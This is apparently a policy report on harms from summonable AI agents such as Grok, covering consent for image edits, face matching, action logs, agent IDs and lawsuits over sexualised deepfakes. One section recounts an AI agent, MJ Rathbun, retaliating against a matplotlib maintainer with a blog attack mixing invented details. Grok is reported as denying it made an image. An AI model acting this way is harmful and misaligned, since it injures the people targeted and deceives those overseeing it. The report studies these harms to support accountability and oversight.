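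A person who has died can't give consent, and their account settings stay as they left them. If Meta had kept its tool, public accounts whose owners had died before July 2026 would have stayed available for AI pictures unless somebody could log in and opt out. Letting close relatives decide seems fairest, at least for some years after the death, although relatives disagree and an operator would have to check who they are. A strict opt-in rule that didn't let relatives consent would also stop a granddaughter from asking the agent to restore a dead grandparent's damaged wedding photo.

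Much of the harm to bereaved families has come from text, however. When users asked Grok for vulgar posts about the Hillsborough disaster, no single person could have consented on behalf of the survivors and the relatives of all 97 victims. A ban on mocking disaster victims would protect these people better than any consent setting, and users could still ask what the inquests found.

### The privacy cost of matching faces

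Likeness matching could catch the trick that defeated X's setting, in which someone saves a protected picture and uploads it again. But to protect people who object, the operator would need a file of their faces and would have to scan every face in every picture that users wanted to edit, including those of many people who had never heard of the system. Many people in the file would already have been harassed. Anyone who stole it would have a list of them, and they could not change their faces as they could a password.

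The runner, who has no account, would have to give xAI her facial data to be protected from its agent. The same data could also be used to tell summoners who is in a picture, which they already ask. An operator might promise not to use it that way, but would be tempted to for as long as it kept the data.

Face-matching errors also matter. Suppose a million people are on file and the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. Checking a new face against the whole file would produce one false match on average, and about 63% of new faces would get at least one. A false match usually causes only an unnecessary refusal, which does little harm, if the file lists people who object. But if it lists people who have agreed to edits, the agent could then alter an image of someone who hasn't.

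A less invasive option is for operators to compute a short fingerprint of a whole picture and compare new uploads with it. The fingerprint usually survives resizing or a change of format, so this would catch most copies of a protected selfie without recognising anyone's face, though it would miss a different photo of the same woman.

Alternatively, the agent could edit only pictures of the summoner. Users who wanted this feature could verify their face, and the agent would compare the picture with that one face rather than with a million. With the same error rate, a wrong match would happen about once in a million requests. The check would also show whether users who write as if they were the person pictured, as in 57 of Fontana and colleagues' cases, are telling the truth. People who never use the feature would not have to give the operator anything, but the agent would still examine their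 faces briefly whenever someone else submitted their photo.

### Would a veto protect the powerful?

The case against target consent is strongest when the target has power. If anyone could stop an agent from discussing them, politicians and large employers would probably be among the first to do it, because they have staff to manage their accounts and more to lose from awkward questions. A rule meant to protect vulnerable people would then mostly benefit those who needed it least. The mayor with the chemical spill could stop all 400 residents from asking the agent whether the water was safe, while a café owner with no press office might not find the setting until after the pile-on.

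That is a good reason not to give anyone a general veto over being discussed, but a much weaker reason to let strangers alter a person's likeness. Checking the mayor's announcement can show readers whether something the mayor chose to say in public is true. An edited picture of the mayor is invented, so readers can't learn anything from it about what the mayor did.

Some people edit pictures in the hope of holding somebody to account. For example, Grok invented a face for the masked ICE agent who shot Renee Good after users asked it to. A rule requiring consent for edits to real people's faces would have stopped that picture without depriving the public of any information. People could still have asked Grok whether a picture was genuine, because that involves reading an image rather than altering it. X's photo setting makes roughly this distinction, since its small print covers modifications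 but not questions.

Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025), which apply to all users, combine the two principles. They forbid sharing sexual images of anyone, including synthetic ones, without that person's express consent. They also protect factual reporting on matters of public interest and information from official sources about public officials. The protection for official sources conflicts somewhat with a separate ban on sharing home addresses, because those sources include property records. An agent would similarly need to withhold private details, no matter how public the source or the person is.

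The line between checking and altering leaves two hard cases. In the first, the user asks the agent to check a rumour about the target instead of a claim the target made. A user who asks whether the runner really broke the record is checking a caption that somebody else wrote about her, and any slander can be presented as a question. An agent could answer freely about what people have said in public and be more careful with accusations against private individuals, for instance by saying nothing unless it finds a reliable source. This rule would not give the accused person a veto, but it would stop the agent from repeating many baseless claims.

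The other hard case is satire. A picture of a finance minister in clown makeup is ordinary political mockery, but the campaign against Daisy Dixon, the philosophy lecturer, began with the same kind of edit. The picture alone does not show the difference, and an AI model can easily mistake a private person for a public figure. An operator could publish a short list of offices, such as national minister and member of parliament, whose holders users may caricature without permission, so that the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Sexual edits of anyone would still need that person's consent. This rule would restrict mockery of officials who fall just short of the list, such as a mayor or a local police chief, though a satirist could still make the picture with other software and post it under their own name.

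## What would an action log need to record?

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Only the agent's operator knew who was running it and what instructions it had. An action log, which records who asked an agent for what, about whom, and what the agent did, could have shown both.

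### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. The agent used a GitHub account to submit a small speed improvement to matplotlib, in response to a task labelled "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says closing the request was routine, because matplotlib accepts new code only when a human can show that they understand it.

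The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh. It had searched his past contributions and the wider web, and it mixed what it found with invented details to portray him as insecure and prejudiced. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article with quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

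Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they wished. Because anyone could claim to be the operator, he asked them to prove it by posting a unique key on one of the agent's accounts. Six days after the attack, somebody published an unsigned statement on the agent's blog. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said the agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they had switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything it did. They also said they had sent the agent only short messages, and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared.

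Public records on GitHub support part of this. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. That pattern fits a program working alone, but a person could have sent it an order at any point. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one man's judgements, but he also gives evidence against his preferred explanation, including that the operator can't be verified and that nobody outside has activity logs beyond GitHub.

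The agent's personality file is also in dispute. The operator published a version that told the agent not to back down and called it a programming god. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when some lines had appeared. Dated versions of the file and the operator's messages from before the attack would probably show who was responsible for what.

### Why a public summons leaves a better trail

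MJ Rathbun had one owner, who gave it orders in private, whereas an order to Grok is a public post with a username and a time. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law has to establish which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable for it. On X, the name on the reply identifies the AI.

The public trail still has gaps. The username may be a pseudonym, and a summoner who deletes the request usually removes the reply with it. Requests that Grok ignores leave no reply, and readers cannot see which rule led it to answer or refuse. The operator already receives all this information and mainly needs to keep it.

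### One entry, field by field

Suppose that one of the fifty strangers who tag an agent about the café owner asks it to rate her manners, then deletes the request that night. The operator's entry could look like this:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summoner | A permanent account number, because usernames change | Account 4471 |
| Target | Everyone the output concerns, and how the agent identified them | The café owner, as author of the original post |
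| Thread | The root post, the post being answered and any quoted post | Her post about laptops |
| Request | The full text, any pictures and the time | 3:12 p.m., asks for a mark out of ten for her manners |
| Output | The full reply, or a note that the agent refused or did not answer | 3:13 p.m., gives her four, with a joke about her customers |
| Rule applied | The result of each check, and the version of the rules in force | Passed the abuse filter under the rules of 2 June |
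| Later deletion | Who removed what, when and why | Summoner deleted the request at 9:40 p.m., and the reply went too |

Even if a log records every action, a missing field can make an entry useless. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage (whether an action is recorded) from fidelity (whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it). If the operator logged only the times of the fifty replies, coverage would be complete, but nobody could tell from the log that they were about the same woman.

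A log that follows existing standards could fail to identify the target of harassment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum fields include the action requested but omit details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would record that a summonable agent posted a reply, but not whom the reply was about.

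*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the rule that matched each request and the resulting decision. Also logging the version of the rules would help after a change like the one in July 2025, when Grok began writing violent posts about Will Stancil. The operator could then list every reply written under the faulty instructions, including those that it or the summoners had deleted, whereas Stancil had to rely on his own screenshots.

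The target is the hardest field to fill in. If the summoner replies to the target's own post, the agent already has the target's account number. The marathon runner has no account, and the caption may not include her name. The operator could store a fingerprint of the photo, which would link later requests about the same picture without identifying her. Requests about a different photo of her would look unrelated. The field also needs room for several people, since a request under one person's post may be about somebody else in the picture.

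### Finding a pile-on in the log

An action log would need to record the target of each request, because harassment spread across many accounts and threads can be hard to see otherwise. Suppose thirty of the fifty strangers tag the agent beneath the café owner's post, and the other twenty quote the post and tag the agent beneath their quotes. The filter passes all fifty replies. The log shows fifty accounts with one request each when sorted by summoner, and thirty requests in one thread and one in each of twenty others when sorted by thread. It shows fifty requests in one afternoon about a woman nobody had asked about the day before when sorted by target.

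A large number of requests does not prove an attack. The mayor who announced that the water was safe would also stand out, with 400 requests in an hour. Staff would have to read some of the entries, and they would quickly see that the residents were asking about water while the strangers were asking for jokes and ratings. The same counts could also be used to limit requests per target.

A log must go back far enough to show a slow harassment campaign. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that some harms take a long time to notice, so operators may need to keep records for extended periods. They also mention a "no-logging" option from Google that kept records for 72 hours. The two people whom users sexualised most often in Fontana and colleagues' sample appeared less than once a day, so a three-day log would typically contain two conversations about each,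 which might not raise concern. Fontana and colleagues ask platforms for a way to identify repeated targeting of the same person.

Storage is not much of an obstacle for text. At Grok's autumn 2025 volume, the operator would have had to log about half a million requests a day, including unanswered ones. At two kilobytes an entry, that is about one gigabyte a day. Pictures would take up far more space.

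### Checking that the log is honest

An operator that writes its own log can leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that a company claiming to log every external action should compare its log with an independent record in which every such action must appear, checking that each entry in one has a match in the other. AskPerplexity's operator could do this with X's record of the account's posts. X's record would not be independent for Grok, because the log and the posts belong to the same business.

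Outsiders could still run a partial test of the log's completeness using public replies they collected themselves. If an auditor drew 1,000 of these at random and found all of them in the log, the share missing would very probably be below 0.3%. The test would not cover requests that Grok ignored or replies deleted before the auditor could collect them.

Each log entry can contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the sequence and can be detected. The operator could recalculate all the codes after making a change, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a recent code.

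### Identifiers and delegated authority

Proposals for identifying agents mostly address cases like MJ Rathbun's, in which no record links the agent to a person. Participants in an expert workshop warned that current logging assumes an identifiable human behind each online action, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The ID contains a unique identifier and can link to other information, such as past incidents. They illustrate this with an agent that creates several others to make scam phone calls:

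1. Each new agent's ID links back to the agent that created it.
2. The phone company stores the ID with the record of each call.
3. Victims complain, and the phone company alerts the police.
4. The police take the IDs to the companies running the agents, perhaps with a warrant, and follow the links to the user.

This kind of ID need not name a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step, identity binding, which verifies a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to number plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. A trusted intermediary can keep the name hidden and release it only when necessary.

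*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user's login provider issues a token (a signed piece of data) that identifies the user, and another token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both and lists what the agent may do. This token can expire. A website can check all three tokens before it lets the agent act. The delegation token may also contain an address for logging the agent's actions.

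These proposals trace different things:

| Proposal | What it would trace | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | The session that acted, and the agents it created | The user, unless the company running the agent keeps a matching record |
| Identity binding | A person or company that can answer for the agent | What that person asked it to do |
| Authenticated delegation | The user who authorised the agent, and the limits they set | An abusive order within those limits |
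| Web Bot Auth, a signature scheme described in Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* | The company that operates a bot | The individual user |

If GitHub had required identity binding, it could have known from the start who ran MJ Rathbun. That wouldn't have settled who ordered the attack, because permission to publish posts doesn't show who chose the subject. On X, the tag already connects each request to an account, so an agent ID would add little. Identity binding would add a legal name, but none of the four proposals would record the target.

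Agents that people run themselves are harder to cover. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the details for future work but suggests that services could require an ID before granting access. Somebody could still post an attack on a person through a website that doesn't require an ID. People could also lend their IDs, and a forged one could lead to a false accusation. Chan, Kolt and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, and think IDs are most justified where an AI system moves money or contacts real people.

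### Who should see the log?

*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. The detail could range from totals, to records without names, to records that identify people. The number of records could range from the whole log to particular entries requested for a stated reason. Each party would get only the access it needs.

Proposals for agent logs usually focus on the user, so the target is easy to overlook. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), proposed US legislation would require agents that represent users to keep real-time records and show them to the user. The user of a summonable agent is the person who summons it, so a rule like this could give an attacker a record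 of the attack without giving the target one.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a separate view for people affected by an agent's action, showing them only the action involving them, the claimed reason for it, the provider responsible and how to seek a remedy. The café owner could use this view to find the twenty replies in threads she was never notified about. The runner could use it only after proving who she was, perhaps by submitting a photo of herself, which many people would reasonably refuse to do.

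A platform that hosts several companies' agents needs request counts from all of them. If strangers make ten requests about the same person to each of five companies' agents, no company sees more than ten. A shared count by target would show fifty without revealing who made the requests.

Police need names only for the case they are investigating. AlgorithmWatch describes a woman it calls Julie, who could not trace her attackers. A log could have helped her by preserving their account numbers even if they had deleted their posts. Someone outside the company, such as a judge, could decide whether to release the numbers.

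Regulators mostly need totals, a history of the rules and a sample of entries to check both against. With those, Ofcom could compare the number of abusive requests before and after X's restrictions in January 2026, and see how many Grok had refused. Researchers could do similar work with records that omit usernames, although that may not make the records anonymous if the text of a request is still searchable.

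### The request that X declined

Fontana and colleagues applied to X for data in late 2025 under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. X refused, and their paper does not give a reason. They instead collected conversations through their own accounts, which they concede probably broke X's rules and describe as a last resort.

Approval might have given them data from before X's January restrictions, which their sample lacks. But they would still have had only public posts, without the refused requests, the rules Grok applied or the posts that users had already deleted. To study how well an agent's safeguards work, researchers also need access to some of the operator's private records.

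### What a log could expose

An action log that helps a target identify an attacker can also help a powerful person identify a critic. Suppose a nurse with a pseudonymous account asks an agent whether a hospital director is telling the truth about an infection. The log links the question to the nurse's account, and a subscription may link that account to a bank card. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that weaker anonymity could lead to doxxing and discourage whistleblowers. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that attackers could steal a database linking IDs to users, or governments could force a company to open it. Logins create a similar risk because the login provider could track what a person's agents do across many services, as South and colleagues note.

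Showing the target a list of who summoned the agent could also start a second pile-on, against the summoners, so the target's view of the log should leave out usernames. The target could find the usernames while the requests are public, but leaving them out protects somebody who regretted a cruel joke and deleted it within the hour. The operator would still have the account number if the police needed it.

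A log that kept every output would also be a store of abusive material. It would still hold each sexualised picture after X had removed the post, and anyone who stole the log would get the pictures sorted by victim. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a complete log a high-value target because it can contain personal data along with the full task.

The operator could reduce the danger by deleting each abusive picture after a few weeks and keeping only a fingerprint and a short written description, unless the target or the police asked it to keep the evidence. If it stored pictures separately from the chain of entries, deleting one would not break the chain. But once a picture was deleted, nobody could check the original judgement, and automated judgements are often wrong, as Fontana and colleagues' reviewer found.

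Even if the log stores no pictures, an index sorted by target is a list of people who have been harassed. An employee with a grudge could use it to look up an ex-partner. The operator should let only a few staff search by name and should record every search in a separate log that those staff cannot edit.

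## Who is responsible: the person who asks, the operator or the platform?

When Grok posts an altered photo of someone, a user wrote the request, xAI's model made the picture, and X published it. xAI argues that the user is responsible. Many of the people pictured blame xAI, as do Oregon and Virginia, which sued the company in November 2026. The main cases are at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided who is responsible for Grok's images. xAI now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, but most of the court papers use the older name.

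### The case against the person who asks

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users in a federal court in Texas. Police had already arrested the man on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and xAI alleges that he broke its terms by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI's terms include an indemnity clause that requires users to cover the company's losses. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI wants the man to pay for his victims' lawsuits against it.

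xAI's policy forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", and the company points to its record of enforcement. In its complaint, it reported suspending 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sending 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio isn't a success rate, because investigations take time and several reports may concern one person.

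However, Oregon alleges that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since 2025, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). A company that wants users to be held responsible for their requests has to give police enough information to find them.

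xAI's position is strongest when the user plainly meant harm. Someone who asks for a degrading picture of a classmate has chosen both the victim and the injury, and it would be strange to hold only the software company responsible. But the law doesn't have to pick one of them. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be liable along with the reader who wrote it.

The case for holding the person who asks responsible is weaker when the harm comes from many users at once. Each of the fifty strangers who tagged an agent under the café owner's post did very little, and suing them one by one would cost her far more than any of them would likely pay.

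### The case against the company

The leading private case is a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A woman using the name Jane Doe filed it in a California federal court on 23 January 2026, after Grok altered a clothed photo of her to show her in a bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) lists eleven claims, including product liability, negligence, privacy violations and defamation. The picture was not labelled as AI-made, and more than a hundred people saw it in the three days it was up. Doe alleges that X refused to remove it and that Grok denied having made it.

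Her main argument is that Grok was badly designed. She alleges that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards and gave Grok standing instructions that allowed almost any adult sexual content. Reuters' tests support the comparison with other companies, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests that Grok fulfilled. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that a chatbot can be a defective product, as a faulty car can.

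Others have sued on similar grounds. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* reports that Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, filed a complaint in New York in January. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, alleging that Grok made abuse images from their photos. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI uses such images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

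Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, brought the lawsuit whose allegations most resemble a pile-on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she alleges that several accounts asked Grok, beneath her own post, for sexualised versions of a photo, and that Grok replied with the pictures. Some removed her hijab, and others showed a racial slur and another insult written on her forehead. She reported the pictures, and alleges that X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. When she went to the police, they advised her to make her account private.

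In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing SpaceXSI for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, after users generated sexualised images of her with Grok. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) describes the company's written defence of 29 October. The company removed the images that broke its terms, and argues that the others could not breach her privacy because reasonable viewers would see that they were AI-made and implausible.

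That argument has some logic, since an invented picture reveals no real secret. But it doesn't address the harm that many targets describe. Daisy Dixon, the philosophy lecturer, felt violated by pictures that she and probably most viewers knew were fake.

The company also argues that it did not determine what users' prompts contained. This matters because data protection law places most duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Asato responds that the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If the court accepts that description, it will be hard to treat the company as uninvolved.

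### The states' claims

Oregon and Virginia relied on consumer protection law, which bars companies from misleading people about their products. Baltimore had done the same in March, arguing that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant, according to Insurance Journal (2026). These claims rest largely on the company's statements and design choices, so it matters less who wrote a particular request.

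Virginia alleges that X's January statements about stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes were misleading, because users could still do this in the separate app and on the website (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation. Ten thousand violations would come to $25 million.

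The company said publicly that abusers had deliberately worked around its safeguards and that it had quickly tightened them. It added that classifiers check every prompt and every finished image. These checks help show that the company takes the problem seriously, but they also make it harder to argue that it had no control over an image that passed them.

Oregon's evidence includes CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images, which the defendants can challenge because it includes pictures of invented people. Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 confirmed cases are probably better evidence that X's January statement was wrong, because they all came from the public account after that statement.

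### The fight over Texas

Much of the argument so far has been about where targets can sue. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to courts in northern Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI wanted to move the class action there because three of the four plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which sign-up screens their clients saw. In late September the judge declined to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

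St. Clair has had less success. In July a New York judge refused to delay moving what is evidently her case to Texas (Mealey's, 2026, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*). xAI has also sued her in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms by suing in New York (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

A target with an X account may therefore have agreed to bring any lawsuit against the company in a court the company chose. The marathon runner, who has no account, has made no such agreement and would probably be freer to sue at home.

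| Who is suing whom | Where | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| xAI against a Grok user | Federal court, Texas | Filed July 2026 |
| Proposed class of targets against xAI | Federal court, California | Judge refused to pause or move it, September 2026 |
| Ashley St. Clair against xAI | New York, apparently moving to Texas | Judge refused to delay the transfer, July 2026 |
| Tennessee teenagers against xAI | Federal court, California | Filed March 2026 |
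| Jess Asato against xAI | High Court, London | Company filed its defence, October 2026 |
| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh against xAI and X | Federal court, California | Filed November 2026 |
| Baltimore against xAI, X and SpaceX | Baltimore Circuit Court | Filed March 2026 |
| Oregon and Virginia, separately, against Musk's companies | State courts | Filed November 2026 |

### Why Section 230 fits badly

Section 230, a US law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) covered in February, a court held that the law barred a claim against X over pornographic material that a user had posted.

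Section 230's protection depends on who provided the information. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so a company can host one post and be an author of another. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, applies this to fact-checks. If a user uploads a fake video made elsewhere, X is only hosting it. If Grok then tells people that the video is genuine, its answer is new information that the company's own system produced.

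Villanueva finds support for both sides in earlier appeal court decisions. One court protected a site whose recommendation tools treated users' posts neutrally. In *Roommates.com*, the same court denied protection to a housing site for making users answer discriminatory questions, but granted it for an open comment box where they could write anything. Another court denied protection to a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors.

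xAI could compare Grok to the comment box, since users decide what to ask. How well the comparison works depends on the request. If a user dictates an insult and Grok repeats it, the words are mostly the user's. If the user asks for Grok's honest opinion of a stranger, the user has supplied little more than a name, and the model has written the insult. A summoner who stays vague to avoid blame may therefore leave the operator with more of it.

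*Defamation by chatbot* (Daily Journal) reports that no court has explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the Tennessee teenagers' suit as a possible test.

The platform's position may differ from the operator's. When AskPerplexity replies on X, Perplexity's system writes the reply and X only hosts it, so X could probably claim protection even if Perplexity could not. X might try the same argument about Grok, because xAI and X Corp. are formally separate companies. A court could well be sceptical, since one business controls the site, the model and the account that posts the replies.

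### False statements about named people

US courts have dealt with false AI statements about people mainly in cases about chatbots and search results that only the user saw. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a man sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the answer didn't communicate a defamatory meaning to a reasonable reader in the journalist's position. The journalist knew that ChatGPT made mistakes and found out within an hour and a half that the claim was false.

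In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman thought the case was too weak to resolve much. He pointed out that the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and that if such warnings are enough to avoid liability, nobody can win this kind of suit.

That reasoning works less well for a summonable agent. The journalist asked the question himself and had good reason to check the answer. People who come across a Grok reply calling the runner a cheat may never have seen a warning, and few would spend an hour and a half checking the claim.

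In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over false claims by Google's former chatbot, Bard, that he had committed sexual assault, Claims Journal reported. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $100 million because Google's AI search summary wrongly stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers cancelled contracts, and the case went back to a state court in January, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

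German courts have acted faster. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop the @grok account from repeating a false statement that the campaign group Campact received government money. The order was against xAI, although a user had prompted the reply. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that Campact discovered the claim because the exchange was public on X. In May 2026 a Munich court similarly barred a search company from repeating an AI summary's false claims that two businesses used dishonest practices. The court set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (Landgericht München I, 2026).

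These are preliminary orders against particular false statements, so they do not award compensation or protect anyone else. They also help only when a statement is false, so they would not cover Grok's rating of someone's manners, which is an opinion.

### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, including AI-made ones, without consent. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images on request. This duty became enforceable in May 2026, according to *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office.

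The person pictured, or somebody acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that the person pictured did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that do not comply.

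The definition of an intimate image covers sexual acts and exposed genitals or female nipples, so an edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini, like the one of Jane Doe, would usually fall outside it. The pictures of Al-Khatahtbeh with insults on her forehead would too, unless they also showed nudity. The definition does not cover text.

Where the duty does apply, it starts only after the target finds the picture and asks for its removal, so it wouldn't help a runner who never learns about the thread. An attacker can also ask Grok for a slightly different picture, which would need a new removal request because it isn't an identical copy. To use the criminal part of the Act against a summoner, prosecutors might have to argue that asking for a picture counts as publishing it, because Grok posts the picture.

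The Act gives targets no right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate had passed unanimously by late January 2026, would let people sue over sexually explicit AI images of themselves.

Platforms can remove content quickly when the law gives them a strong reason. In the 2024 audit described earlier, researchers reported 25 AI-made nude images to X as copyright violations and another 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright group within about a day, but none of the others in three weeks. The difference is too large to be due to chance. US law protects a platform from copyright claims only if it removes infringing material promptly, and no similar rule applied to non-consensual nudity at the time.

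The audit predates the 48-hour duty. Its images did not show real people, so X's moderators received no complaints from anyone pictured. The newer evidence, such as targets' accounts of ignored reports, is less systematic. Repeating the audit now would show whether the Act has closed the gap.

Copyright could give some targets a faster route. Someone who took a selfie usually owns the rights to it and could argue that Grok's edit infringes them. The runner could not make this claim because the photographer owns the rights to the picture of her.

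### Regulators, bans and blocks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their own design. The European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026, and its investigation was still open in December. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under this law mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle examined how Grok and X fit together and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have included it. One of the reports also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". A duty to assess risk does little to hold a platform responsible for its own agent if the platform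 can decide that the agent falls outside the assessment.

The EU has also banned AI tools for making nudified images, and the ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has.

Minnesota has a similar ban, which xAI sued to block. On 4 September a federal judge refused to do so, finding that the state's interest in protecting the public heavily outweighed the company's, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department had taken the company's side. Mike Masnick, no admirer of Musk, argued in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law is not limited to nudifying apps, so the company's objection isn't frivolous.

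In the UK, Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom said in February that the Act did not let it investigate images made in the standalone Grok app, so the investigation covers what happens on X. As of October, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok in January, but both lifted their blocks within about a month. A national block gets a company's attention, but it also prevents harmless uses of Grok.

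### When the attack isn't sexual

Nearly all of these cases and laws concern sexual images. The Hamburg order is an exception, but it protected an organisation from a single false claim. A café owner who gets fifty mocking replies in an afternoon would have very little law to rely on.

She has no intimate picture to report, and the jokes and ratings are mostly opinions. Harassment laws generally require repeated conduct by the same person. In England, someone must act against a target on at least two occasions, and US federal stalking law requires at least two acts. Each of the fifty strangers asked only once. A prosecutor could try to show that they planned it together, but most pile-ons aren't planned.

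The operator is the only party that acted fifty times, so a lawyer might argue that its account harassed her repeatedly. The lawyer would probably have to show that the operator knew or should have known about it. An action log sorted by target would make this much easier to prove, which gives operators a reason not to keep one unless the law requires it.

Swiss law goes further than most, since it let Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, file a criminal complaint over a single vulgar roast.

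Sometimes no one party can be held responsible for the whole harm. For example, Grok invented a face for the masked ICE agent, and other people supplied an uninvolved man's name. The man could probably sue some of those people for defamation. His claim against the company would be much weaker because Grok's picture named nobody, even though it helped make the accusation convincing.

The Digital Services Act is the most promising of these laws for addressing non-sexual pile-ons, because it covers a platform's design as well as individual posts. The Commission could ask X how many people become the subject of dozens of requests in a day, and how it responds. But as Villanueva notes, the Act is vague about when a harm becomes "systemic", and an afternoon of harassment against one café owner probably wouldn't qualify.
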